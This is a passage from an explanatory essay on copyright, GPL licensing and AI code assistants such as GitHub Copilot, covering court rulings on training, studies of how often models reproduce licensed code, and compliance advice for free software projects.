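Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria reached a similar result in *Kadrey v. Meta* for a different reason. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's training highly transformative and ruled for the company because the thirteen authors had no evidence of market harm. Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison of the complaint in his own case to one about teaching schoolchildren to write well, saying that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. The same objection applies to Reda's example of a reader in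 a bookshop, because that reader won't produce code for millions of people.

The first US appellate ruling on AI training went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had used thousands of headnotes, the summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, to train a rival legal search engine. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit rejected its fair use defence, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

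A developer suing GitHub would argue that Copilot also competes with the people whose code it was trained on. GitHub could answer that Ross was trying to replace Westlaw, while Copilot doesn't replace most of the programs in its training data. That answer is weaker for small code libraries, because a programmer who gets a working function from Copilot may no longer need the library.

The panel also held that copyright protected the headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called this a mistake about merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect an expression when there are only a few ways to express the idea. Merger matters a great deal for software because there may be only a few sensible ways to write a short function.

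None of this establishes a general rule. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, the US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training may be fair use and some may not. Friedman's statement that training on public data is fair use was too broad, because fair use depends on the data, the product and the evidence of harm.

### Is the model a work based on the code?

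Kuhn thought the model was "probably" a work based on its inputs, because GitHub had invoked fair use when it could have said it wasn't infringing at all. This is weak evidence, because GitHub needed a defence for the copies it made during training whatever the model contains, and defendants often make both arguments. Kuhn accepted that nobody could settle the question without examining the model, which he didn't expect GitHub to hand over unless forced.

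A better argument is that a model can store protected code in another form. A reader of Reda's essay compared this to compressing a video, which loses detail but doesn't remove the copyright. By this reasoning, the model may be a copy of code that Copilot can reproduce exactly, such as one famous function, but not of a program that affected the parameters only slightly and that nobody could recover from them.

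In November 2025, two European courts differed on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which simple prompts could extract, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover those copies. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store its training images. Both were first-instance rulings. Under the Munich reasoning, developers would have a claim over Copilot's model only if they could show that it had memorised their code.

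### Source code or compiled program?

Fitzpatrick considered Robertson's question of whether a model is a compiled version of its training data or something more like source code. He saw a close analogy between a compiler and a trained model, because both turn input into output without human help.

He then argued that changing a model doesn't make it a different one. Practitioners treat a fine-tuned model, one trained further for a narrower task, as a form of the original, so in his view Copilot was still GPT-3. He compared this to the search program grep, which is the same program whether it is compiled for Intel or ARM chips. He also argued that new training data changes a model's output but not the underlying algorithm, just as editing a program's source changes the executable but not the compiler. He concluded that models are "significantly closer to being source code than a simple executable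 file".

The conclusion doesn't follow. A compiler is itself a program that people normally run in compiled form, so a model can resemble a compiler without being source code. The grep example doesn't support the conclusion either, because grep's source and its executable are both grep. And if, as in his last comparison, the training data corresponds to source code and the training algorithm to a compiler, then the model corresponds to the executable.

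The rival analogy, which compares training to compiling, is more natural, since nobody writes a model's parameters by hand or can read them as a program. But it is also flawed, because compiling a program preserves what it does, and a model trained on a thousand sorting functions predicts text instead of sorting.

Version 3 of the GPL offers a more practical test, defining source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". For a model, the preferred form depends on the modification. Developers who want a model to handle another programming language will usually start from its parameters, because further training takes much less computation than training from scratch, but they may need the original data and training scripts to remove an unwanted behavior or someone's code. The FSF's later criteria for machine learning, which cover both data and software, fit this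 mixed answer better than either option in Robertson's question does.

Even a clear answer wouldn't show that GitHub had infringed anything, because the definition determines what a distributor must hand over once the GPL covers a work, not whether the GPL covers the model.

### The AGPL

GitHub never gave users a copy of the model, so the AGPL's extra condition on network use could apply where the ordinary GPL's conditions don't. The table shows the consequences for GitHub under version 3 of each licence.

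| Legal finding | GPL | AGPL |
|---|---|---|
| Training is fair use, and the model is not a work based on the code | No obligation | No obligation |
| Training is not fair use, but the model is not a work based on the code | The licence arguably permits private copies for training | The same, since Copilot is not a modified version of the program |
| The model is a work based on the code, and no exception excuses it | GitHub owes source code only if it distributes the model | GitHub must offer source code to Copilot's users |

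Training on AGPL code probably doesn't infringe the AGPL unless the model is a modified version of that code. If it is, GitHub could not easily fix the problem by publishing the model and its data, because the model would also be based on code whose licences conflict with the AGPL, such as code available only under version 2 of the GPL. GitHub would have to retrain without the AGPL code, settle with its authors or withdraw the model.

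### Who owns the model?

There may be no copyright in a model's parameters, because US copyright requires a human author and an algorithm sets the parameters. In *Artificial Code*, Asay applies the same requirement to programs written by AI and concludes that many of them fall into the public domain. A developer could argue that its engineers' choices of data and settings amount to authorship, but the engineers didn't choose the individual parameter values. The software that runs the training does have human authors, and they or their employer hold the copyright in it. If the parameters contain somebody's protected code, that person keeps the copyright in it.

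A model without copyright would be awkward for the FSF. Stallman thinks models should carry free licences, but a copyleft licence on such a model would have no force under copyright law, and the company that trained it could still keep it secret.

### The FSF's own book

The *Bartz* settlement gave the FSF a possible claim of its own. The pirated data included *Free as in Freedom*, Sam Williams's biography of Stallman, to which the FSF holds the copyright. Krzysztof Siewicz responded for the FSF to a notice about the settlement in March 2026. He wrote that if the FSF joined a lawsuit like *Bartz* and found that Anthropic had violated its licence, "we would certainly request user freedom as compensation". Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* questioned whether any court would order a company to open its models as a remedy.

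An obvious objection is that the book was already free to download. The FSF and O'Reilly had published it under the GNU Free Documentation License, which lets anyone use it for any purpose without payment. A commenter on Slashdot answered that this is a copyleft licence, so a work derived from the book must be free too. But another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's users never receive the model, so even then they might have no right to its source.

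The objection is strong. Anthropic settled over pirated copies, but the FSF had given everyone permission to copy this book. The FSF would have to base its demand on the training or the model, and Alsup had ruled that the training was fair use. Siewicz made the demand conditional on finding a violation. His statement is more convincing as an account of what the FSF would want than as a legal threat.

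### Should the FSF seek a change in the law?

Kuhn would have liked copyright law to put the public first, but he expected proprietary software and media companies to control copyright legislation indefinitely. He therefore recommended "a copyleft maximalist approach", which means claiming everything that copyright allows until courts or legislatures take it away. He argued that companies exploit any concession free software projects make, while claiming as much protection as they can for their own work. Companies can also restrict software through contracts and patents, whereas free software can compel others only through copyleft. DeVault's *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* made a simpler case for enforcement, arguing that anyone who wants copyright to protect proprietary software must accept that it protects open source equally.

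Reda thought that this strategy would backfire, because it would also strengthen proprietary licences, which are far more common. She feared that if the law treated Copilot's output as derived from its training data, machine output would gain copyright too, and a music label could generate every imaginable tune and forbid others to use them. That fear is exaggerated, because a copy can infringe copyright without qualifying for copyright itself.

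A narrower fair use doctrine is the more serious danger. Free software developers often write programs that work with proprietary ones, and the fair use rulings in *Sega* and *Google v. Oracle* protect that work. If training required permission, large companies could buy licences, but volunteers building a free model could not. Others besides AI companies share these worries. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists briefs supporting Ross from Heather Meeker, a lawyer known for her work on open source licensing, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

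Kuhn's approach could narrow fair use even if he was recommending a position for court and not asking for a new law. A ruling for the copyright holders of GPL code would set a precedent for every other copyright holder, including Microsoft.

However, weak copyright also has a drawback for free software. Asay expects companies to turn to secrecy and patents as AI writes more code that nobody can copyright.

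The FSF could avoid some of this conflict by campaigning for disclosure instead of broader copyright. A law that made companies publish their training data would help users study and rebuild models without giving proprietary software any new protection. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the FSF wants the complete training inputs.

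## Copied code in Copilot's output: infringement, liability and compliance

A programmer who ships a copy of somebody's GPL code can infringe copyright even if GitHub was allowed to train Copilot on that code. Robertson therefore asked about Copilot's output separately.

### What a claimant must prove

In the United States, a developer who sues for infringement must show that she owns a valid copyright, that the defendant copied her code, and that the copied part contains enough protected expression to make the two works substantially similar. Someone who wrote the same code independently hasn't infringed. Few defendants admit to copying, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the original and the similarity between the two works. If the developer can't prove access, a court can still infer copying when the similarity is too striking to be a coincidence.

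Access is easy to argue when the code was public on GitHub. Copying of protected expression is harder to argue, because copyright covers how a programmer wrote something, not the method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) lists the abstraction-filtration-comparison test as one test for non-literal copying. A court first breaks the program into levels, from its overall purpose down to single lines. It then filters out ideas, standard techniques and anything dictated by efficiency or the hardware, and compares what remains. Very little may remain of a six-line function that counts the words in a file. Claims are stronger for long passages with arbitrary choices, such as unusual names and comments.

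### Ronacher's example

In early July 2021 the programmer Armin Ronacher posted a recording of Copilot writing out a famous function from *Quake III Arena*, a video game whose source code id Software had released under the GPL in 2005. The function quickly estimates $1/\sqrt{x}$, which games use to calculate lighting. It treats the bits of a number as an integer, halves it and subtracts the result from an unexplained constant. A programmer had left a swear word in a comment beside the constant, and Copilot reproduced the comments along with the code. Copilot then suggested a licence for the file, and Kuhn noted that it was not copyleft.

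If the user only ran the code at home, the GPL required nothing. If she distributed a game containing it, she had to keep the copyright notices, include the licence, release the whole game under the GPL and provide its source code. She could not put the function under the licence that Copilot offered, because only the copyright holder can do that.

An experienced programmer would probably have recognised the function, and anyone could have searched the web for the constant. A beginner had no reason to search, and the suggested licence would have reassured her. Ignorance can reduce the damages but isn't a defence, so the copyright holder could have sued her or her employer. The holder could also have sued GitHub, for producing the copy or for helping her to infringe. GitHub could have answered that she had asked for the code and decided to keep it.

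Fitzpatrick took the recording as proof that Copilot returned training data verbatim and concluded that such output infringed copyright. The recording does prove verbatim copying, but it would support a lawsuit less well than it seems to. The function's method and constant are probably free for anyone to use, so copyright would probably protect only the comments and a few arbitrary choices. Versions of the function also predate the game, so id Software might not own all of it. The most likely claimant, id, has also had the same owner as GitHub since Microsoft bought id's parent company in March 2021.

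### How often models copy

In mid-2021, GitHub published its own study of how often Copilot's output matches its training data exactly or almost exactly. Of 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial, 473 (about 0.1%) had long overlaps with the training data. After removing repeats and trivial matches by hand, GitHub counted 41 real cases, or roughly one per user every ten weeks. Each of the 41 passages appeared in at least ten files. One was the text of the GPL, which appeared in the training data more than 700,000 times.

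The study suggests that Copilot mostly repeated things that many people had already copied. But GitHub was studying its own product, and outsiders could not check the result.

*CodeIPPrompt*, an outside test from 2023, found intellectual property violations in every model it covered. In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) objected that *CodeIPPrompt* had treated any output of licensed code as a violation, although open licences permit reuse if their conditions are met. They asked how often models copy code and whether the models can then name the right licence.

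First they needed a way to tell copying from coincidence. They had a model called WizardCoder, whose training data is public, complete 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that it had never seen. Similar text alone didn't separate the two groups, because the model sometimes matched simple functions it hadn't seen. They therefore counted a result as strikingly similar only if it met four conditions:

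- the original function body had more than ten lines
- its cyclomatic complexity, a measure of the number of paths through the code, was above three
- the text similarity was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1
- at least one comment was identical

Twenty-four outputs met all four criteria, and every one came from the training data. In a second round with new functions and two models, 33 more outputs met them, again all from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then reviewed those 33 pairs without knowing their origin. On average, each reviewer ruled out independent creation in 32 of them.

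Xu and colleagues then gave 14 models the openings of 4,187 functions from widely reused, clearly licensed files and asked for the rest. When an output was strikingly similar to the original, they asked the model for the code's licence. The table gives six of the results.

| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Correct licence | Correct licence, copyleft code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 (2.17%) | 73% | 0 of 4 |
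| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 69% | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 74% | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% | 0 of 1 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% | no cases |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | no cases | no cases |

The often-quoted range of 0.88% to 2.01% covers only the three best programming models. Copyleft code made up about 27% of the benchmark but only 25 of the 435 strikingly similar outputs from all 14 models, or about 6%. That is good news for GPL developers, but the finding about copyleft licences therefore rests on very few cases. Xu and colleagues suspected that some companies filter their models' answers to avoid admitting that code came from a copyleft project.

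These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users receive copied code. The prompts came from popular functions and included the original names and descriptions, which makes copying more likely. But the standard misses any copy whose comments the model changed or dropped, and the test covered only single Python functions. In a 2025 talk announced in OpenChain Project's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025), Oscar Goñi reported that similar code may be more common than earlier work found when researchers compare outputs with a broader set of open source code. The 14 models date from 2023 and 2024, and programmers have since moved to agents that write much longer pieces of code.

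Even a low rate produces many copies when enough people use a tool. If each suggestion has a probability $p$ of containing a copy, and suggestions are independent, the chance of at least one copy in $n$ suggestions is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each function had a 1% chance of containing copied code, a hundred functions would have a 63% chance of containing at least one copy. At GitHub's much lower rate of one case per ten user-weeks, a company with 1,000 programmers would see about a hundred cases a week. Most would probably be too generic to support a claim, but someone would have to check them.

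Nobody knows how this compares with code written by people. When stefanha (2025) cited the 0.88% to 2.01% range in *How to check copyright?*, part of an LWN discussion, a reader called farnz asked how much human-written code is strikingly similar to existing open source. People copy too, sometimes without realising it. The results for functions outside WizardCoder's training data show that a model rarely meets the standard by coincidence, but they don't measure how often programmers meet it by copying from memory or from a browser tab. Without that figure, a company can't tell whether Copilot adds to its risk or replaces one source of copying with another.

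### Do users carry the risk?

Kuhn argued that GitHub had left users to defend themselves against accusations of violating the GPL, because Friedman had said that Copilot's output belonged to the operator but had not promised to pay anyone's legal costs. Kuhn also expected users' liability to grow as Copilot improved, because a tool that is better at producing complete solutions is more likely to produce copylefted ones. Companies could buy scanners that look for copyleft code, but free tools for this were still at an early stage. He advised anyone who wanted to avoid infringement not to use Copilot.

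He was right that the user is easiest to sue, because the user publishes the code. The evidence for growing liability is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' results, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 were far better at programming than Codestral but copied less, so a better model doesn't necessarily copy at a higher rate. But the amount of generated code has grown enormously, so total exposure could grow even if the rate of copying falls.

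In 2022 GitHub added an optional filter that checks a suggestion, along with about 150 characters of the surrounding code, against public code on GitHub and hides the suggestion if they match or nearly match. It later added references, which show the user the matching repositories and their licences. Abramson and Emami had wanted an assistant that would show its sources, and the references partly provide this. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products, and to pay any judgment or settlement, if they had used the built-in filters.

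The filter would probably have caught the *Quake* function. But it can't find code hosted only outside GitHub, and it lets through suggestions that differ enough from the original. In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist who writes mathematical software, complained that Copilot had emitted "large chunks of my copyrighted code, with no attribution, no LGPL license" while the filter was on. (The LGPL is a weaker copyleft licence for code libraries.) References may also lead the user to the wrong terms if someone has copied GPL code into a repository with an MIT licence.

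Microsoft's indemnity covers only money. A company with GPL code in its product still has to comply with the licence or remove the code, because the indemnity doesn't give it permission from the author. The indemnity also doesn't help volunteers on free or personal plans, who include many free software developers.

### How a developer could find copies

A copyright holder can search public repositories for distinctive names and comments, or give Copilot the opening of her own function and see whether it reproduces the rest, as Xu and colleagues did. The second method can show that the tool reproduces her code, but not which users have accepted it. If a company ships the copy in a proprietary program, she may have to analyse the executable or wait until a lawsuit gives her access to the company's records. *CodeGenLink* (2025), a research tool that looks for the likely origin and licence of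 generated code, is more useful to a programmer who receives a suggestion than to an author looking for copies.

Developers have few ways to protect their code in advance. Xu and colleagues suggested putting licence information in every file instead of once per project. Their results for StarCoder2 give some support for this. Its makers had checked licences file by file to exclude copyleft code, and none of its 13 strikingly similar outputs was copyleft. An earlier dataset that relied on each repository's overall licence had let some copyleft code through. But a notice helps only if the company training the model respects it.

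### Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022 anonymous programmers filed a proposed class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in California. They mainly claimed that Copilot reproduced their code without the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms. Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, forbids removing or altering these details, which the Act calls copyright management information, when that would help someone to infringe. The programmers also claimed that the defendants had broken the open source licences on the programmers' code.

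The plaintiffs did not plead ordinary copyright infringement, probably for practical reasons. US authors must register a work before they can sue for infringement, and few free software developers do. A DMCA claim over missing notices requires no registration and allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. An infringement claim would also have invited a fair use defence. It would have forced the court to examine each programmer's code separately, which is difficult in a class action, whereas missing notices seemed to wrong every programmer in the same way.

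The strategy failed on the DMCA claim. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed claims including fraud, unjust enrichment and negligence in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *doe 1 v github*. In 2024 he dismissed what was left of the DMCA claim because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. They appealed, arguing in the *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* (2025) that section 1202(b) does not require identical copies.

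The Ninth Circuit ruled for GitHub on 16 September 2026 in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. It found that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue, but had not described a violation. A violation requires removing or altering the copyright management information on a copy of an existing work, and in the court's view Copilot creates new works that never had it. Two claims for breach of contract remain.

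In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had filed a brief opposing the programmers' reading of the law. EFF feared that a narrow rule about removing notices would become a new source of liability for anyone whose work resembled somebody else's. The fear is reasonable, but the ruling is hard to square with the complaint, which included examples of "essentially verbatim" output. It seems odd to call the result a new work when a tool reproduces a function and leaves out the notice.

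The programmers' possible answer was that the defendants stripped the notices before or during training. The court refused to consider this argument because, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported, the programmers had not made clear early enough that they were pursuing it. Other plaintiffs could still raise it, so the title of CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) goes too far in crediting the court with saving AI training. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported GitHub in the case, acknowledges in the same article that generated code can still infringe copyright and that close similarity can be evidence that someone removed a notice.

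Under the ruling, GPL developers can no longer use the easiest claim over missing credit. They can still sue for infringement, but they have to register their code and prove copying for each work.

### Can anyone own generated code?

Copyright requires a human author, and this rule applies to generated code as well as to models. A federal appeals court confirmed it in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. That January, the US Copyright Office had concluded that prompts alone don't normally make users authors, because prompts don't give them enough control over the result. Users can own what they write themselves, including their changes to generated code, and possibly how they select and arrange that code.

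Suppose a developer generates an entire program from a few prompts and publishes it under the GPL. If a company put the program in a proprietary product, she would probably have no copyright with which to enforce the license's copyleft terms. If she had written half of the program herself, the GPL would protect that half, and the company would have to work out which parts she wrote.

Businesses have the same problem. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that they are documenting what their engineers contribute and relying more on trade secrets. A free software project can also document its contributors' work, but it can't keep its source code secret.

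### Complying with the GPL

A Copilot user who knows that a suggestion came from a GPL program can comply with the licence in the ordinary way, but users usually don't know where a suggestion came from. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, published in June 2026, offers a practical answer, "Copyleft Everything". If a user releases her work under a copyleft licence that is compatible with most others, she will already meet the main condition of any copyleft code she has unknowingly included.

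This is sensible advice, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. Code available only under version 2 of the GPL can't go into a program under version 3, and a copyleft licence doesn't restore a missing copyright notice. Permissive licences also require notices, and most of the copied functions that Xu and colleagues found were under permissive licences. The advice also doesn't help a company that wants to keep its program proprietary.

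The committee that the Conservancy set up in 2022 led to the joint statement of October 2024, which described an ideal AI programming system. The Conservancy now calls that statement a thought experiment and says no existing system meets it. Its 2026 recommendations are for people who use existing systems, some because their employers require it. The Conservancy says contributors should review generated code until they understand it, disclose which system and version they used and how it helped, and save their prompts and notes as if these were part of the source code. A patch for a copyleft project must carry the project's licence, whatever courts eventually decide about training.

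The Conservancy supports projects that refuse generated code, but it considers proprietary AI tools an acceptable compromise when they greatly speed up work on free software. This position differs sharply from Kuhn's advice to avoid Copilot. The Conservancy also asks people not to assume that these systems are "copyright-washing-machines that ruin copyleft", since the legal questions are still open.

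The FSF has said less. In September 2025 Siewicz led a session at the GNU Tools Cauldron, a conference in Porto for developers of GNU's compiler and related tools. The programme, GNU Tools Cauldron's *Licensing Birds of a Feather* (2025), listed AI-generated contributions to GNU as a topic. According to FAUN.dev's *FSF Talks GPL Compliance and AI Code at GNU Cauldron*, he discussed whether copyright protects such code and whether the code might infringe someone else's copyright. He compared it with code that programmers paste from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which raises many of the same problems, and said contributors needed clear guidelines.

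GCC, GNU's compiler project, adopted its own rule the following July. The project declines any legally significant contribution that contains or derives from AI-generated material, according to *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026). The threshold for legal significance is about 15 lines, roughly the length of the *Quake* function, and maintainers may make an exception for test cases. The rule spares maintainers from deciding who owns generated code, but they still depend on contributors to disclose their use of AI.
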